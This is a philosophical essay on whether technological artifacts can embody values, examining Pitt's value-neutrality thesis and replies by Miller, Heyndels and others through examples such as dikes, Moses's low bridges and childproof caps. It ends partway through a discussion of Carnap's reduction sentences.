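# Can values be properties of technological artifacts?

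## What is claimed when an artifact is called safe or fair

Philosophers of technology disagree about whether values such as safety and fairness can be properties of the things people make, or whether they belong only to the people who make, use and judge those things. The sentences "this dike is six metres high" and "this dike is safe" illustrate the difficulty. They have the same grammar, and both seem to describe the dike itself. A surveyor can measure the height, and if two surveyors get different answers, at least one has made a mistake that they know how to find.

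Safety is harder to check. An engineer who calls the dike safe is assuming a certain sea level, storms of a certain strength, and people behind the dike whom a flood would harm. If the sea rises by half a metre, the dike becomes less safe, even though the dike itself hasn't changed. The engineer also has to decide how much risk is too much. Two engineers can agree that the sea will come over the dike about once in a thousand years and still disagree about whether the dike is safe, because one of them thinks that is too often for a city.

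So safety depends on things outside the dike, and calling the dike safe also involves a judgment about what is acceptable. The judgment causes most of the difficulty. Whether the dike is higher than the church door also depends on something outside the dike, but we can check that with a tape measure. If a property is anything that can truly be said of a thing, then being higher than the church door is a property of the dike, and nothing so far rules out that being safe is one too.

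### Three meanings of "having values"

Someone who says that an artifact has values may mean that it holds values as a person does, caring about something and acting on it. They may mean that the artifact is good or bad. Or they may mean that it serves or violates a specific value, such as safety, fairness or privacy.

A childproof cap on a medicine bottle illustrates the difference between serving a value, holding values and being good. The cap serves the safety of children because small children cannot open it. It holds no values because it is a piece of plastic. Whether it is a good cap is open to argument, since a patient with arthritis may not be able to open it either. That patient could fairly complain that the cap protects children but reduces the patient's independence, which is another named value.

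Hardly anyone believes that caps and dikes hold values as people do, but some writers have come close by treating technology as a moral agent. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that anything that makes a difference to a system is an agent. Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues (2026) warn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* that such talk is often just an emphatic way of denying that technology is neutral. It conflates three ideas: that technologies are laden with values, that they shape what people do, and that they meet the criteria for moral agency. One can call a dike safe without accepting Latour's view of agency.

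The opposite view is that moral words apply only to agents and their acts. In the 2014 essay collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Kroes and Verbeek describe this as the traditional position in ethics. On this position, calling a gun morally bad is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy. They add that calling the gun morally neutral is the same mistake. A defender of neutrality who starts from this position can therefore only mean by "neutral" that moral words do not apply to guns at all.

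"Good" and "bad" are also ambiguous. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, distinguishes things that are just plain good, good of their kind, good for someone, and good for something, as scissors are good for cutting fabric. With artifacts, the confusion is usually between working well and being morally good. In an essay in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Maarten Franssen discusses the machine in Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony", which cuts an account of the crime into the skin of the condemned. It is a good instrument of torture, and Franssen thinks this makes it morally worse. He offers a grammatical test to tell the two senses apart. One can say "this is an instrument of torture, and it is bad", but one cannot split "this is a good saw" into "this is a saw, and it is good", because the thing is good only as a saw and might make a terrible knife.

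The claim about named values matters most here. Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality* that the debate is about "value" as a countable noun, as when autonomy, fairness and loyalty are called values. He is arguing against Joseph Pitt, the best-known defender of neutrality, who defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, an endorsement that moves people to act. Only something with a mind can endorse, so no dike could have a value on Pitt's definition. Heyndels replies that a value is what people endorse, not their endorsement of it. This seems right, at least for sentences like the one about the dike, because the engineer who calls the dike safe does not mean that it endorses safety.

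Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, consider someone who calls a chemical plant safe. The speaker means that accidents are unlikely as long as the staff run the plant properly, not merely that the staff run it safely. These claims differ because a careful crew might get through a whole year without an accident in a dangerous plant.

"Fair" works in much the same way. Someone who calls a waiting room's numbered-ticket machine fair means that people who arrive earlier will go in earlier, provided the receptionist follows the numbers. A doctor might object that order of arrival is unfair to the sickest patients. The two agree about what the machine does but disagree about what patients owe each other.

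### The value-neutrality thesis

In this debate, an artifact is an object that people made on purpose to do something. The definition includes dikes, knives and computer programs, but excludes by-products such as sawdust. Heyndels also excludes a path that walkers have unintentionally worn into a field and a beaver dam.

Pitt states the value-neutrality thesis as follows: "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values." He accepts that people use artifacts for good and ill, but he holds that the values belong to the people. His main argument is that nobody can find a value in the object. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, according to Franssen and colleagues, but it is common elsewhere, and people often state it as if it were obvious. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself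 and gave the example of GPS, which was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

The strong form of the thesis is about what is possible. Kroes and van de Poel state it as the claim that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values, and Heyndels includes "necessarily" in his version. Pitt seems to hold the strong form too, since he writes that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values".

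The strong form of the thesis is that no artifact could embody a value, so a single possible artifact that does would refute it. This makes it easier to refute than a claim about only the artifacts that happen to exist. Critics do not have to show that most artifacts embody values, and they can grant that an ordinary hammer is neutral.

The most famous example in this literature comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that the city builder Robert Moses had made the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses. According to Winner, Moses did this for racist reasons, to keep people who could not afford cars, many of them black, away from the beaches. Historians have disputed both the motive and the effect. Kroes and van de Poel accept Winner's version for the sake of argument, because they need only a possible case and some city builder could have done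 what Winner describes.

That makes the archival evidence irrelevant to the dispute, but a harder question remains. Even if a builder did put up such bridges, a defender of neutrality will say that the racism was the builder's and that the bridges are merely low. More detail about the case will not settle who is right. That requires an account of what it takes for an artifact to embody a value, and much of the literature consists of attempts to supply one.

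Refuting the strong thesis would not show how many artifacts embody values, or whether the bench outside the station is hostile. Nor would it rule out weaker kinds of neutrality. Heyndels mentions one on which artifacts embody values, but these always conflict and cancel each other out. He doubts that anyone could make sense of such a calculation.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic, final and instrumental

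Which values does the thesis deny to artifacts? To answer that, philosophers rely on two distinctions that sound alike.

One distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. An *intrinsic* property, such as the shape of a dike, belongs to a thing regardless of anything else. An *extrinsic* or relational property, such as the dike's position between the sea and a village, depends on how the thing relates to other things.

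Being a dike is also an extrinsic property, though less obviously so. A glacier could leave a ridge of clay physically identical to the dike, but the ridge would not be an artifact, because nobody made it to keep water out. Kroes and van de Poel conclude that if the neutrality thesis meant only that artifacts have no value by virtue of their intrinsic properties, it would be about lumps of matter rather than artifacts as such. The thesis would then probably be true, but someone who thinks that dikes can embody safety could accept it without giving up that view.

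The other distinction is between *instrumental* value, which a thing has if it is worth something for what it leads to, and *final* value, which it has if it is worth something for its own sake. A painkiller has instrumental value because it brings relief, and most people would say that the relief has final value. Nobody in this debate denies that artifacts have instrumental value, since a knife is plainly useful for cutting. Kroes and van de Poel conclude that an interesting neutrality thesis has to be about final values, and they count safety as one.

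Philosophers long treated these distinctions as one, assuming that to value a thing for its own sake is to value it for what it is in itself. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argued that the two distinctions are separate, and that a thing can have final value because of its relations to other things.

An object can plausibly be valued for its own sake because of its relation to something else. Suppose a woman keeps her dead mother's wedding ring and refuses to swap it for another that is identical down to the scratches. Her reason cannot be the metal or the shape, since the two rings share those, and she doesn't keep the ring for anything it does. She seems to value it for its own sake because her mother wore it, which is a relation between the ring and a person. Korsgaard's examples include beautifully enamelled frying pans, which people may value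 for their own sakes partly because the pans are useful in their lives. The pans are closer to the present subject because what they do is part of the reason for valuing them.

Not everyone accepts that this category exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), set out the claim that some final values are not intrinsic, and name Korsgaard among the philosophers who defend it against the traditional view. Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), agrees that Korsgaard was right to separate the two questions, but describes the ring differently. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of something else, his marriage, though not as a means to anything, so on her description the ring is not a case of final value.

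One can also accept the example and keep the old view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) notes that much depends on what sort of thing can have value. If the daughter values the fact that this ring was her mother's, then the relation is part of what she values, and the value doesn't depend on anything outside it. The dispute is still open, so any argument that artifacts embody final values through their relations to people rests on a contested idea.

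Even if the idea is sound, the ring is a poor counterexample to neutrality, as Kroes and van de Poel acknowledge. Its value to the daughter doesn't depend on how the goldsmith designed it. A pebble from her mother's pocket might have meant as much to her. To refute the thesis in a way that matters to designers, they need an artifact whose final value comes from its designed features. They think a dike designed for safety is such a case.

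### What people value and what is valuable

The fact that the daughter values the ring does not show that the ring is valuable. Langton gives the example of a child, who may love a tattered teddy bear that has no value. Langton also points out that something can have instrumental value when nobody values it, as penicillin did for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do.

A common way to mark the difference is to say that a thing is valuable if it is *fitting* to value it, or if there is good reason to. Kroes and van de Poel use a version of this as a test: if something is valuable, then there are reasons to respond to it favourably, by protecting it, admiring it or caring for it. But having such reasons does not show that the thing is valuable. Someone who has promised to hand over a vase tomorrow has a reason to protect it today even if it is worthless, because the reason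 comes from the promise.

Franssen asks about kinds of artifact rather than individual objects, and looks for reasons that anyone would have. To show why, he imagines a medal that saved his great-grandfather's life in the trenches by deflecting a bullet. He may have reason to cherish it. Other people have reason not to damage it, out of consideration for him, but no reason to cherish it themselves, and nothing about medals in general follows from the story.

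The claim that a dike is safe has to meet that wider standard. Suppose muskrats have burrowed through the inside of the dike without anyone noticing, and the villagers trust it and are grateful for it. A survey would measure how much they trust the dike, but checking whether it is safe would require inspecting it for burrows.

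## The argument that values cannot be found in things

Joseph Pitt doubts that anyone could find a value in a dike the way an inspector can find burrows by digging into it. He made his case in 2014, in Kroes and Verbeek's collection. His main example, taken from Langdon Winner, is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways. Pitt is willing to suppose that Robert Moses wanted to keep black people away from the beaches, but he asks where in the bridges we could find that wish, or any other value.

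### The blueprint

Pitt imagines looking at a drawing of an overpass with someone who believes that it embodies Moses's racism. "Please point to the place where we see the value," he writes. The other person might point to the double-headed arrow marked with the height of the overpass, but that number is only the distance from the road to the underside of the bridge. The drawing has many other numbers, including the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks on what principle anyone could call the height a human value and the depth a mere measurement.

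He thinks looking at the bridge itself doesn't help. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

The questions about colour and weight are about what sort of thing a value would be if a bridge could contain one. They aren't a problem for anyone who doesn't expect values to have physical properties. The question about the two numbers is harder to dismiss, because anyone who says that the bridge embodies racism has to explain how its height is connected to racism in a way that its roadbed is not.

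Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If artifacts embody values in a non-trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. It is not possible to identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts either embody no values at all or embody them only in a trivial sense.

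The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Miller rejects both, while Heyndels rejects only the second.

Pitt never explicitly defends the first premise, but Miller finds two possible reasons for it in the essay. One is pragmatism, the view that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes a difference to our lives. Values that nobody could detect would seem to make no difference. The other is Pitt's belief that values move people to act, which may seem to require that people can recognise them.

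Pitt also considers a way around the second premise. G. E. Moore held that goodness is a real but simple property that cannot be reduced to natural properties such as pleasantness. Someone might say the same about the value of a bridge and no longer expect that value to have a weight. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, describe Pitt's two answers: First, we still could not say where in the bridge the value was, so calling it real would be a figure of speech. Second, the value would belong to the bridge itself rather than to any human being, and we would need an explanation of what such a "technological" value could be. It is reasonable to ask for that explanation, but asking for a location seems less reasonable, since we cannot say where in a bridge its age is either.

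### Hume, Ayer and the word "positivist"

David Hume looked for values in this way long before Pitt. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he asked readers to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact they call vice. He wrote that they would find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they looked into themselves and found a feeling of disapproval.

In *The Author Replies*, a response to reviewers of his book *Thinking about Technology*, Pitt also reads Hume's *Treatise* as an inquiry into what makes people act. Hume's answer was that the passions move people to act and reason alone does not. Pitt's own account of values starts from the same question.

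In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer turned the demand for observable facts into a test of meaning. He held that a sentence states a fact only if it is true by definition or some observation could count for or against it. "Stealing is wrong" meets neither condition, so Ayer concluded that it expresses a feeling rather than stating a fact.

Pitt's questions about colour and weight sound like Ayer, who brought the ideas of the logical positivists to English readers, and several critics have called Pitt a positivist. Costa and Andrade do so because he seems to accept that something exists only if we can identify it empirically. The reviewers of his book had already disagreed about the label in 2000. Allchin (2000), in *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of "Thinking about"*, complained that Pitt rarely departs from logical positivism. Shrader-Frechette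 (2000), in *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, also called him a positivist, but her evidence was his belief that no set of values is demonstrably better than another, which Hume's followers could also hold. In the same journal issue, Thompson (2000), in *Thinking about Thinking about Technology*, described Pitt's theory of knowledge as "thoroughly pragmatist".

Pitt sides with Thompson. He calls himself a pragmatist in method, after the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, and a Humean about morals. The label "positivist" refers to his demand that we be able to identify values empirically, which he can make without Ayer's theory of meaning.

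Ayer's theory would not help Pitt much. It might show that "this bridge is unjust" only expresses a feeling, but a racist who admired Moses could say "this bridge embodies Moses's racism" with approval, and a historian could say it without expressing any feeling. Pitt also thinks that values are real and explain a good deal of what people do, though he locates them in people. His case therefore depends heavily on what he takes a value to be.

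### What Pitt means by a value

Pitt knew that it would be unfair to settle the dispute by definition. If he merely asserted that artifacts cannot have values, he wrote, "then I win by default". He accepted that he owed his readers an argument.

In his reply to the reviewers of his book, he illustrates his view that a value is an endorsement that moves people to act. A person may think at one age that partying matters most, later that saving for the children's education does, and later still that saving for retirement does. These priorities change as the person learns, and they explain what the person does.

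Costa and Andrade object that this definition does what Pitt said a definition should not do. Because it makes every value a mental state, it rules out values in dikes before anyone has examined a dike. Miller makes a similar charge against the first premise. Heyndels agrees with the charge but thinks it applies to the second premise instead. Someone could hold that embodied values would have to be identifiable whatever values turn out to be. Pitt's definition guarantees only that nobody will ever identify one in an artifact.

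The blueprint passage is much less persuasive if we keep the definition in mind. If a value is an endorsement, then Pitt is asking us to point to the part of the drawing that contains Moses's approval of a beach without black visitors. Of course we cannot, because his approval was in his head and would have been there whatever he built.

Miller defines a value more broadly, as anything that serves as a basis for telling states of affairs apart and ranking some above others, according to how much people want them or how things ought to be. This leaves open whether a material object could embody a value. It also drops the link with motivation, which he thinks is not essential. He says he may value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do mathematics, and excellence in archery without wanting to watch it.

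These examples may not be a serious problem for Pitt. Heyndels suggests that Pitt could reply by separating values that motivate people from values that people merely appreciate. Heyndels's own objection, that a value is what people endorse, applies even if every value motivates somebody.

Suppose the villagers behind a dike would rather have dry houses than flooded ones. Under Pitt's definition, the value is their endorsement of dry houses, which leads them to build and repair the dike. Under Miller's, it is their basis for ranking dry houses above flooded ones. Under Heyndels's, it is the safety they endorse. It sounds absurd to say that the dike contains the villagers' endorsement, but not that it provides safety.

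Pitt's definition of value rules out values in artifacts, but his critics' broader definitions do not establish that artifacts can have them. A defender of neutrality can agree that the villagers endorse safety and still say that the dike is only a bank of clay they use to get it.

Pitt's own definition may not rule out artifacts embodying values, however. Costa and Andrade point out that embodying a value is different from having one. A signed contract embodies an agreement, although the paper cannot agree to anything. If a dike could embody the villagers' endorsement in a similar way, it would not matter that dikes cannot endorse anything. Pitt would ask what "embodies" adds to the fact that some people wanted dry houses and built a dike. That is a fair question, and his opponents need to answer it on any definition of value.

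Costa and Andrade also call the definition circular, because to prefer a state of affairs is already to value it. This objection seems weaker, since economists often describe people's preferences by what they choose, and someone who starts from choices could define values in terms of preferences without circularity.

Their objection about moral values is stronger. Pitt's definition covers a taste for jazz as well as a commitment to justice, and he tries to distinguish moral values by saying that a moral theory should lead us to a good life. But if values are only endorsements, then adopting a theory of the good life is another endorsement. Pitt can accept this, since he already believes that there is no valid argument for privileging one set of values over another. But he can then no longer say that Moses's values were worse than anybody else's, except as an expression of his own values.

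### Three conclusions

Near the end of his essay, Pitt separates three claims. One, which he calls very strong, is that artifacts do not embody values. Another is that even if artifacts could embody human values, each would involve so many that saying so would tell us nothing significant. A third is that we do not know whether artifacts embody values, because we do not know what values look like. Pitt says he has "more seriously been elaborating a defense" of the claim that there are too many values.

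This is surprising after the blueprint passage, which seems to be about whether there are any values in the bridge at all. Taken alone, the passage supports only the claim of ignorance. If I search a house for something without knowing what it looks like, my failure to find it is poor evidence that it isn't there. Pitt can move from "we cannot find values in artifacts" to "there are none" only by using the first premise, that embodied values would have to be identifiable.

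The claim that there are too many values does not support the neutrality thesis either. An artifact that embodies two hundred values is not neutral, since a neutral artifact would embody none. At most, Pitt would have shown that it is pointless to say which values an artifact embodies. Perhaps this is what he means when he writes that technologies cannot embody values in any "legitimate" sense, but an artifact can embody values even if there is no point in listing them.

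Miller keeps both possibilities in his reconstruction, so its conclusion has the form "either none or only trivially". Heyndels deliberately leaves out the second because his target is the strong form of the neutrality thesis. If he shows that we can identify values in artifacts, that thesis loses its main support. Pitt could still say that we would identify far too many values, which is the claim he defends most seriously and which needs a separate reply.

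### Whose values the stadium holds

Pitt claims that if artifacts contained their makers' values, they would contain too many. An artifact usually results from a great many decisions by different people, and every decision involves values. If all these values end up in the artifact, he argues, then picking out one of them as *the* value of the artifact is arbitrary.

The people who use the artifact then bring values of their own. Pitt's example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech. The university's president may see it as a source of prestige, the players as a step towards a professional career, and the students as a symbol of everything good about the place. Someone else may think that a huge stadium betrays what a university is for. Pitt asks whose values the stadium embodies. He says much the same about the F-16 fighter jet, a weapon that people also admire for its engineering and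 speed.

Miller answers with a comparison to money, borrowed from the philosopher John Searle. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share the belief that it is, yet this is an objective fact, and anyone who doubts it is mistaken. In the same way, he argues, a cross in a church embodies religious values even if one visitor sees it as a piece of carpentry. The stadium is a less clear case, but that doesn't show that no case is clear.

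The comparison works well for crosses and flags, whose meaning depends on what a community takes them to mean. It works less well for the stadium, which Pitt chose because people do not agree about it. It does not fit the safety of a dike at all, because a dike full of muskrat burrows is unsafe even if all the villagers think it is safe, whereas a banknote is money as long as enough people believe that it is.

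Miller adds that the physical object limits what people can plausibly see in it. A university that did not care about football would not have built such a large stadium, and nobody could see a dozen shabby benches beside a field as a monument to the university's prestige. This helps Miller's case, although several of Pitt's interpretations fit the actual stadium equally well.

Costa and Andrade reply more generally that we may learn nothing about a thing from people's reasons for helping to make it. With the childproof cap, for example, the toolmaker may have wanted to keep a job, the manager may have wanted a promotion, and the company wanted to make money. Children's safety, rather than any of these motives, explains why a parent has to press the cap down before turning it. So we can choose among the values that went into the cap in at least one non-arbitrary way, by asking which of them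 explains how it works.

The same answer would help with the two numbers on Pitt's blueprint. If Winner's account is right, Moses's racism explains the height of the overpass but not the depth of the roadbed.

Pitt also points out that bus makers might have seen an opportunity and started selling lower, cheaper buses, which would have let black passengers reach the beaches. Miller thinks that such cases show at most that consequences are unreliable evidence of the values in an artifact. He leaves open whether an artifact can embody a value when its effects are contrary to that value. Pitt's example gives some reason to doubt that it can, because if buses of every kind had always passed easily under the bridges, it would be hard to say what remained of the racism apart from the story about Moses.

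### The charge of triviality

Pitt supports the claim that every decision involves values with a 1953 paper by the philosopher of science Richard Rudner. Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without deciding how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Miller illustrates the point with two ways of casting a concrete ceiling, one well tried and the other newer but much cheaper. Engineers must decide how sure to be that the new method is safe before they use it, and those who care more about safety will ask for more evidence than those who care more about cost.

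Pitt accepts that the finished ceiling reflects how the engineers weighed safety against cost. But he thinks the same is true of everything people decide, and that decisions about technology are not special. "Technology is value-laden" then means only that human decisions are value-laden, which nobody disputes.

Miller replies that technology is special because it lasts. Moses built his bridges when segregation was widespread and eugenics was respectable. American attitudes have changed a great deal since then, but in Winner's version of the story, the bridges continued to block buses. Later changes of opinion could not alter the values Moses had built into them.

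An obvious objection is that people can rebuild bridges, and that customs can be hard to change too. Miller answers that large artifacts are hard to change in their own ways. The New York subway has few lifts and many narrow platforms and stairs. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water pipes and power lines. Old computers are also hard to change, because the people who understood them have often left. In 2015 a single Commodore Amiga, about thirty years old, still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. A high school student had programmed it in the 1980s, and the schools occasionally called him back to maintain it. A new system would have cost at least $1.5 million.

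These examples show why it matters what people build, but they may not answer Pitt. A landslide can also close a road to buses for fifty years without embodying anyone's values. Pitt could agree that the effects of Moses's decision lasted for decades and still insist that the low bridge itself embodied no values. The durability of artifacts makes their values important only if they have values.

The word "trivial" is also ambiguous. A claim can be trivial because it is unimportant, or because it is true of everything and so uninformative about the case at hand. Miller's reply deals mainly with importance, whereas Pitt objects that the claim is uninformative.

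A simpler answer to that complaint is that it isn't trivial to say a particular artifact embodies a particular value, even if every artifact trivially reflects some values or other. Every newspaper article reflects somebody's decisions about what to include, but it isn't trivial to say that a particular article favours the government, because many articles do not. Similarly, it isn't trivial to say that a bridge embodies racism, because most bridges do not. Rudner's argument shows that every design decision involves some judgment about which risks are acceptable, but it doesn't establish which values went into any particular design, which is what people usually want to know.

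### Blaming the machine

In his last argument, Pitt suspects that people who find values in technology do so because they want something other than themselves to blame. If someone uses a machine to do harm, "You can't blame the machine", he writes, because the person chose to use it. This fits his argument ten years earlier, in *Ethical Colonialism* (Pitt 2004), that the use of an artifact reveals the norms of its users and not of the artifact.

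Pitt connects the argument with the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He saw it on a car bumper at Virginia Tech in the late 1970s and says it first drew him into the philosophy of technology. Even he thought in 2000 that there was "clearly something right there, but also something missing".

Miller replies that people can also use the neutrality thesis to evade responsibility. Arms dealers use it to say that they merely supply tools. At Nuremberg, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as a man concerned only with technical matters. He later wrote that he had exploited technicians' readiness to think of their work as morally neutral.

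Costa and Andrade observe that no court would accept "the gun made me do it" as a defense. Critics of guns do not ask courts to accept it, but argue that some artifacts make certain harms easier to cause or more severe. Allchin gives the example of a gun with a two-part trigger that requires an adult's hands. A child who picks it up is less likely to kill someone than a child who picks up an ordinary gun. Attributing part of the risk to the gun's design does not reduce anyone's responsibility, and it means the manufacturer bears some too.

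Blaming the user of an artifact need not reduce the blame on its maker. If a driver speeds through a village in a car whose manufacturer knew that the brakes were faulty, the driver and the manufacturer may both be fully to blame for the accident. Heyndels even thinks that a main purpose of saying that artifacts embody values is to remind their creators that they are responsible for them.

None of this shows whether artifacts embody values, since people may use either a true or a false belief as an excuse. Pitt also suspects that some of his opponents are ideologues whose claims no evidence could refute. Costa and Andrade rightly answer that this suspicion is itself hard to refute, since it concerns hidden motives. It is also irrelevant to whether artifacts embody values, because bad motives would not make his opponents' arguments any worse.

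Miller thinks the dispute has practical consequences. He describes a television series in which people stop dying and officials build furnaces to burn those they judge unworthy of living. He argues that if the furnaces are neutral, building them is permissible and only using them can be wrong. A defender of neutrality will answer that the engineers should refuse to build them because they know what the officials will do. Miller says this is a weaker reason to refuse, since the engineers would have to weigh the furnaces' possible bad uses against any good ones.

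But a defender of neutrality does not have to weigh uses in this way. One can believe that it is always wrong to supply the means of mass murder, whatever the benefits, without believing that furnaces contain values. The practical difference between accepting and rejecting neutrality may therefore be smaller than Miller suggests. If there were no difference, a consistent pragmatist would have to call the dispute empty and give up both the neutrality thesis and its denial.

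## Whether a real property must be observable

Pitt's argument depends on the premise that if an artifact embodied a value, we could identify the value empirically from the artifact. One objection is that this confuses whether something exists with whether anyone can find out that it does. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head on the day he died, even though nobody will ever know what it was.

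Miller makes this complaint and supports it with examples. He imagines a blind woman who admires excellence in archery and collects memorabilia of great archers. She might not recognise a great archer who was shooting right in front of her, but the archer would still be excellent. Miller concludes that someone can embody a value even if a person who cares about that value cannot tell that they do.

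Heyndels replies that sight is only one way of finding things out. The woman could listen to how the archer talks about the sport, feel how steadily she draws the bow, or notice how long she takes to shoot. She could also ask a friend where the arrows landed. Even if she had no way of telling, that would be a problem for Pitt only if he meant that everybody must be able to identify every value, which would be an uncharitable reading.

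Miller's other examples are designs that work because people overlook them. A law banning black visitors from the beaches would probably have met opposition, whereas the low bridges in Winner's story did not. The high bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never wonder why the bars are there. Heyndels agrees that such values are hard to identify but points out that this doesn't make them unidentifiable. Miller himself later writes that designers and historians may identify values that everyone else misses. Winner began his research into the bridges by wondering why they were so low.

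Heyndels says that a real counterexample would be an artifact with a value that nobody could identify, and that Miller doesn't provide one. It is hard to see how anyone could, since a critic would have to identify the value to convince us that the artifact had it. A critic can at most describe a hypothetical case. Suppose a builder lowers a bridge to keep buses out but tells nobody and leaves no papers, and a flood carries the bridge away before any bus comes near it. If bridges can embody racism at all, this one probably did, and nobody will ever find out. A defender of the premise may answer that someone could have found out at the time by questioning the builder. Whether the case refutes the premise therefore depends on what "identifiable" means.

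### Identifiable by whom, and by what method

Pitt doesn't say who has to be able to identify the values. Heyndels gives the example of the code that determines which posts people see on Twitter. Someone who can't program could read it without learning whether it boosts the owner's posts, but a programmer might be able to tell. It would be strange to say that the code has this feature only for programmers.

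Pitt doesn't say what methods are allowed either. The logical positivist Rudolf Carnap was more careful in the 1930s. In *Testability and Meaning*, he called a property observable for a person if that person can decide, in suitable circumstances and after a few observations, whether a thing has it. Red is observable for most people but not for someone who is colour-blind. An electric field of a given strength is not observable for anybody, because detecting it takes instruments, and we need many other observations to establish that they are the right ones.

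Carnap allowed that talk of electric fields can be meaningful. He required only that it connect, perhaps through many intermediate steps, with things people can observe. These observations need not be possible as things stand. For example, his pencil was black, so he could not confirm that it was red, but he could say what he would have seen if it had been.

Carnap also distinguished between being able to have evidence for something and having a method for getting it. Suppose doctors find that some patients with a certain disease develop a particular symptom and others do not. They may want to say that some healthy people, too, are disposed to develop the symptom and others aren't. But if the doctors cannot produce the disease, they cannot test a healthy person for this disposition and can only wait to see whether the person falls ill. He thought the concept could still be useful to science.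 The doctors might later discover a chemical in the blood of exactly those patients who develop the symptom, which would give them a test.

An engineer who wants to know whether a dike would survive a great storm is in a similar position. The engineer can't produce the storm, but can wait for one or test for features that go with strength, such as dense clay and an absence of burrows. The premise is believable only if "identifiable" means that some possible evidence would count for or against the presence of the value. If it meant "observable at a glance", the premise would rule out electric fields, and if it meant "testable with methods we have now", the premise would rule out the patients' disposition until someone found the chemical.

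### Weight and colour

Pitt asks what colour a value is and how much it weighs, as if colour and weight were simple examples of properties that are in things, but both are more complicated than that.

BIPM's *Declaration 2 of the 3rd CGPM (1901)* defines a body's weight as its mass multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a brick in Pitt's bridge has a mass of 3 kilograms. At standard gravity on Earth, 9.80665 metres per second squared, it weighs 3 × 9.80665, or about 29.4 newtons. NASA gives the Moon's average surface gravity as 1.62 metres per second squared, so on the Moon the brick would weigh 3 × 1.62, or about 4.9 newtons. Moving the brick to the Moon would therefore reduce its weight by about five-sixths without changing the brick itself.

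Miller similarly thinks a gun floating alone in space is neutral, because no one is there to use it or be hurt by it. If aliens found it and it couldn't harm them, it would not embody for them the values it arguably embodies for us.

Pitt could ask about mass instead, since the brick has the same mass everywhere. But he would then need a reason to count only properties like mass, and that reason couldn't also rule out weight.

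Colour is more controversial. In *Color Relationalism*, Cohen argues that colours are relations between things, perceivers and circumstances. He describes two identical strips, one on a yellowish background and the other on a greenish one. The first looks lighter and greener, and the second looks darker and yellower. Cohen thinks it would be arbitrary to call only one of these appearances correct. If neither is correct, it is hard to see how anyone ever perceives a colour correctly. He concludes that both are correct, because a strip has one colour for a viewer in one setting and another colour for the same viewer in the other.

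This doesn't make every judgment about colour true. Cohen gives the example of someone who sees an object under a car park's sodium lamps without realising that the light is unusual. The object may really be grey for that person in that light, but the person will be wrong to believe it is grey in ordinary conditions.

Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, reject Cohen's view. They think that colours are ways in which surfaces reflect light, and that the definition of colour, like that of length, should not refer to perceivers. They describe two people with normal vision, Brit and Mitt, looking at a coloured chip in good light. The chip looks green to Brit, with no trace of blue or yellow, but slightly yellowish to Mitt. Byrne and Hilbert say that at most one of them is right about the exact shade, and that we may never find out which. They accept that some facts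 about colour may be unknowable, and quote Cohen as saying that he isn't convinced such facts are objectionable.

Both views of colour are awkward for Pitt. If Cohen is right, colour depends on who is looking, though Pitt uses it as his example of a property that is in things. If Byrne and Hilbert are right, things may have exact colours that nobody can identify, even though colour in general is easy to see.

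So a property can be real, and people can be wrong about it, even if it depends on something outside the thing that has it. That safety depends on the sea and the villagers is therefore no reason to deny that it is a property of dikes. This doesn't show that safety is such a property, however. We know exactly how weight depends on mass and gravity, but we have no formula for how much danger is acceptable.

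A defender of neutrality could also say that the brick contributes the mass to its weight and the Moon contributes the gravity, and that the dike likewise contributes the clay and the villagers contribute the value. That description seems reasonable. But nobody concludes from the Moon's contribution that the weight belongs to the Moon and not to the brick, so we would need a further argument to conclude that the safety belongs only to the villagers.

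### Why solubility is hard to define

Calling a dike safe is partly a claim about what would happen in a storm, and many ordinary properties are like this. A sugar cube in a dry cupboard is soluble even though it is not dissolving. Solubility is a *disposition*, a property of behaving in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers who wanted to tie every scientific term to observation found dispositions surprisingly difficult.

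Carnap considered an obvious definition of "soluble in water":

- A thing is soluble if and only if, whenever it is in water, it dissolves.

He then imagined a wooden match that had never been in water and that he had burnt completely the day before. Wood doesn't dissolve, so the match wasn't soluble. But in the logic he was using, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Because the match was never in water, "whenever it is in water, it dissolves" is true, and the match is soluble by the definition. By the same reasoning, if "safe" meant "whenever a great storm comes, the dike holds", a dike full of burrows would be safe as long as someone demolished it before the next great storm.

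Carnap gave up on defining the word and proposed what he called a *reduction sentence*:

- Whenever a thing is in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves.

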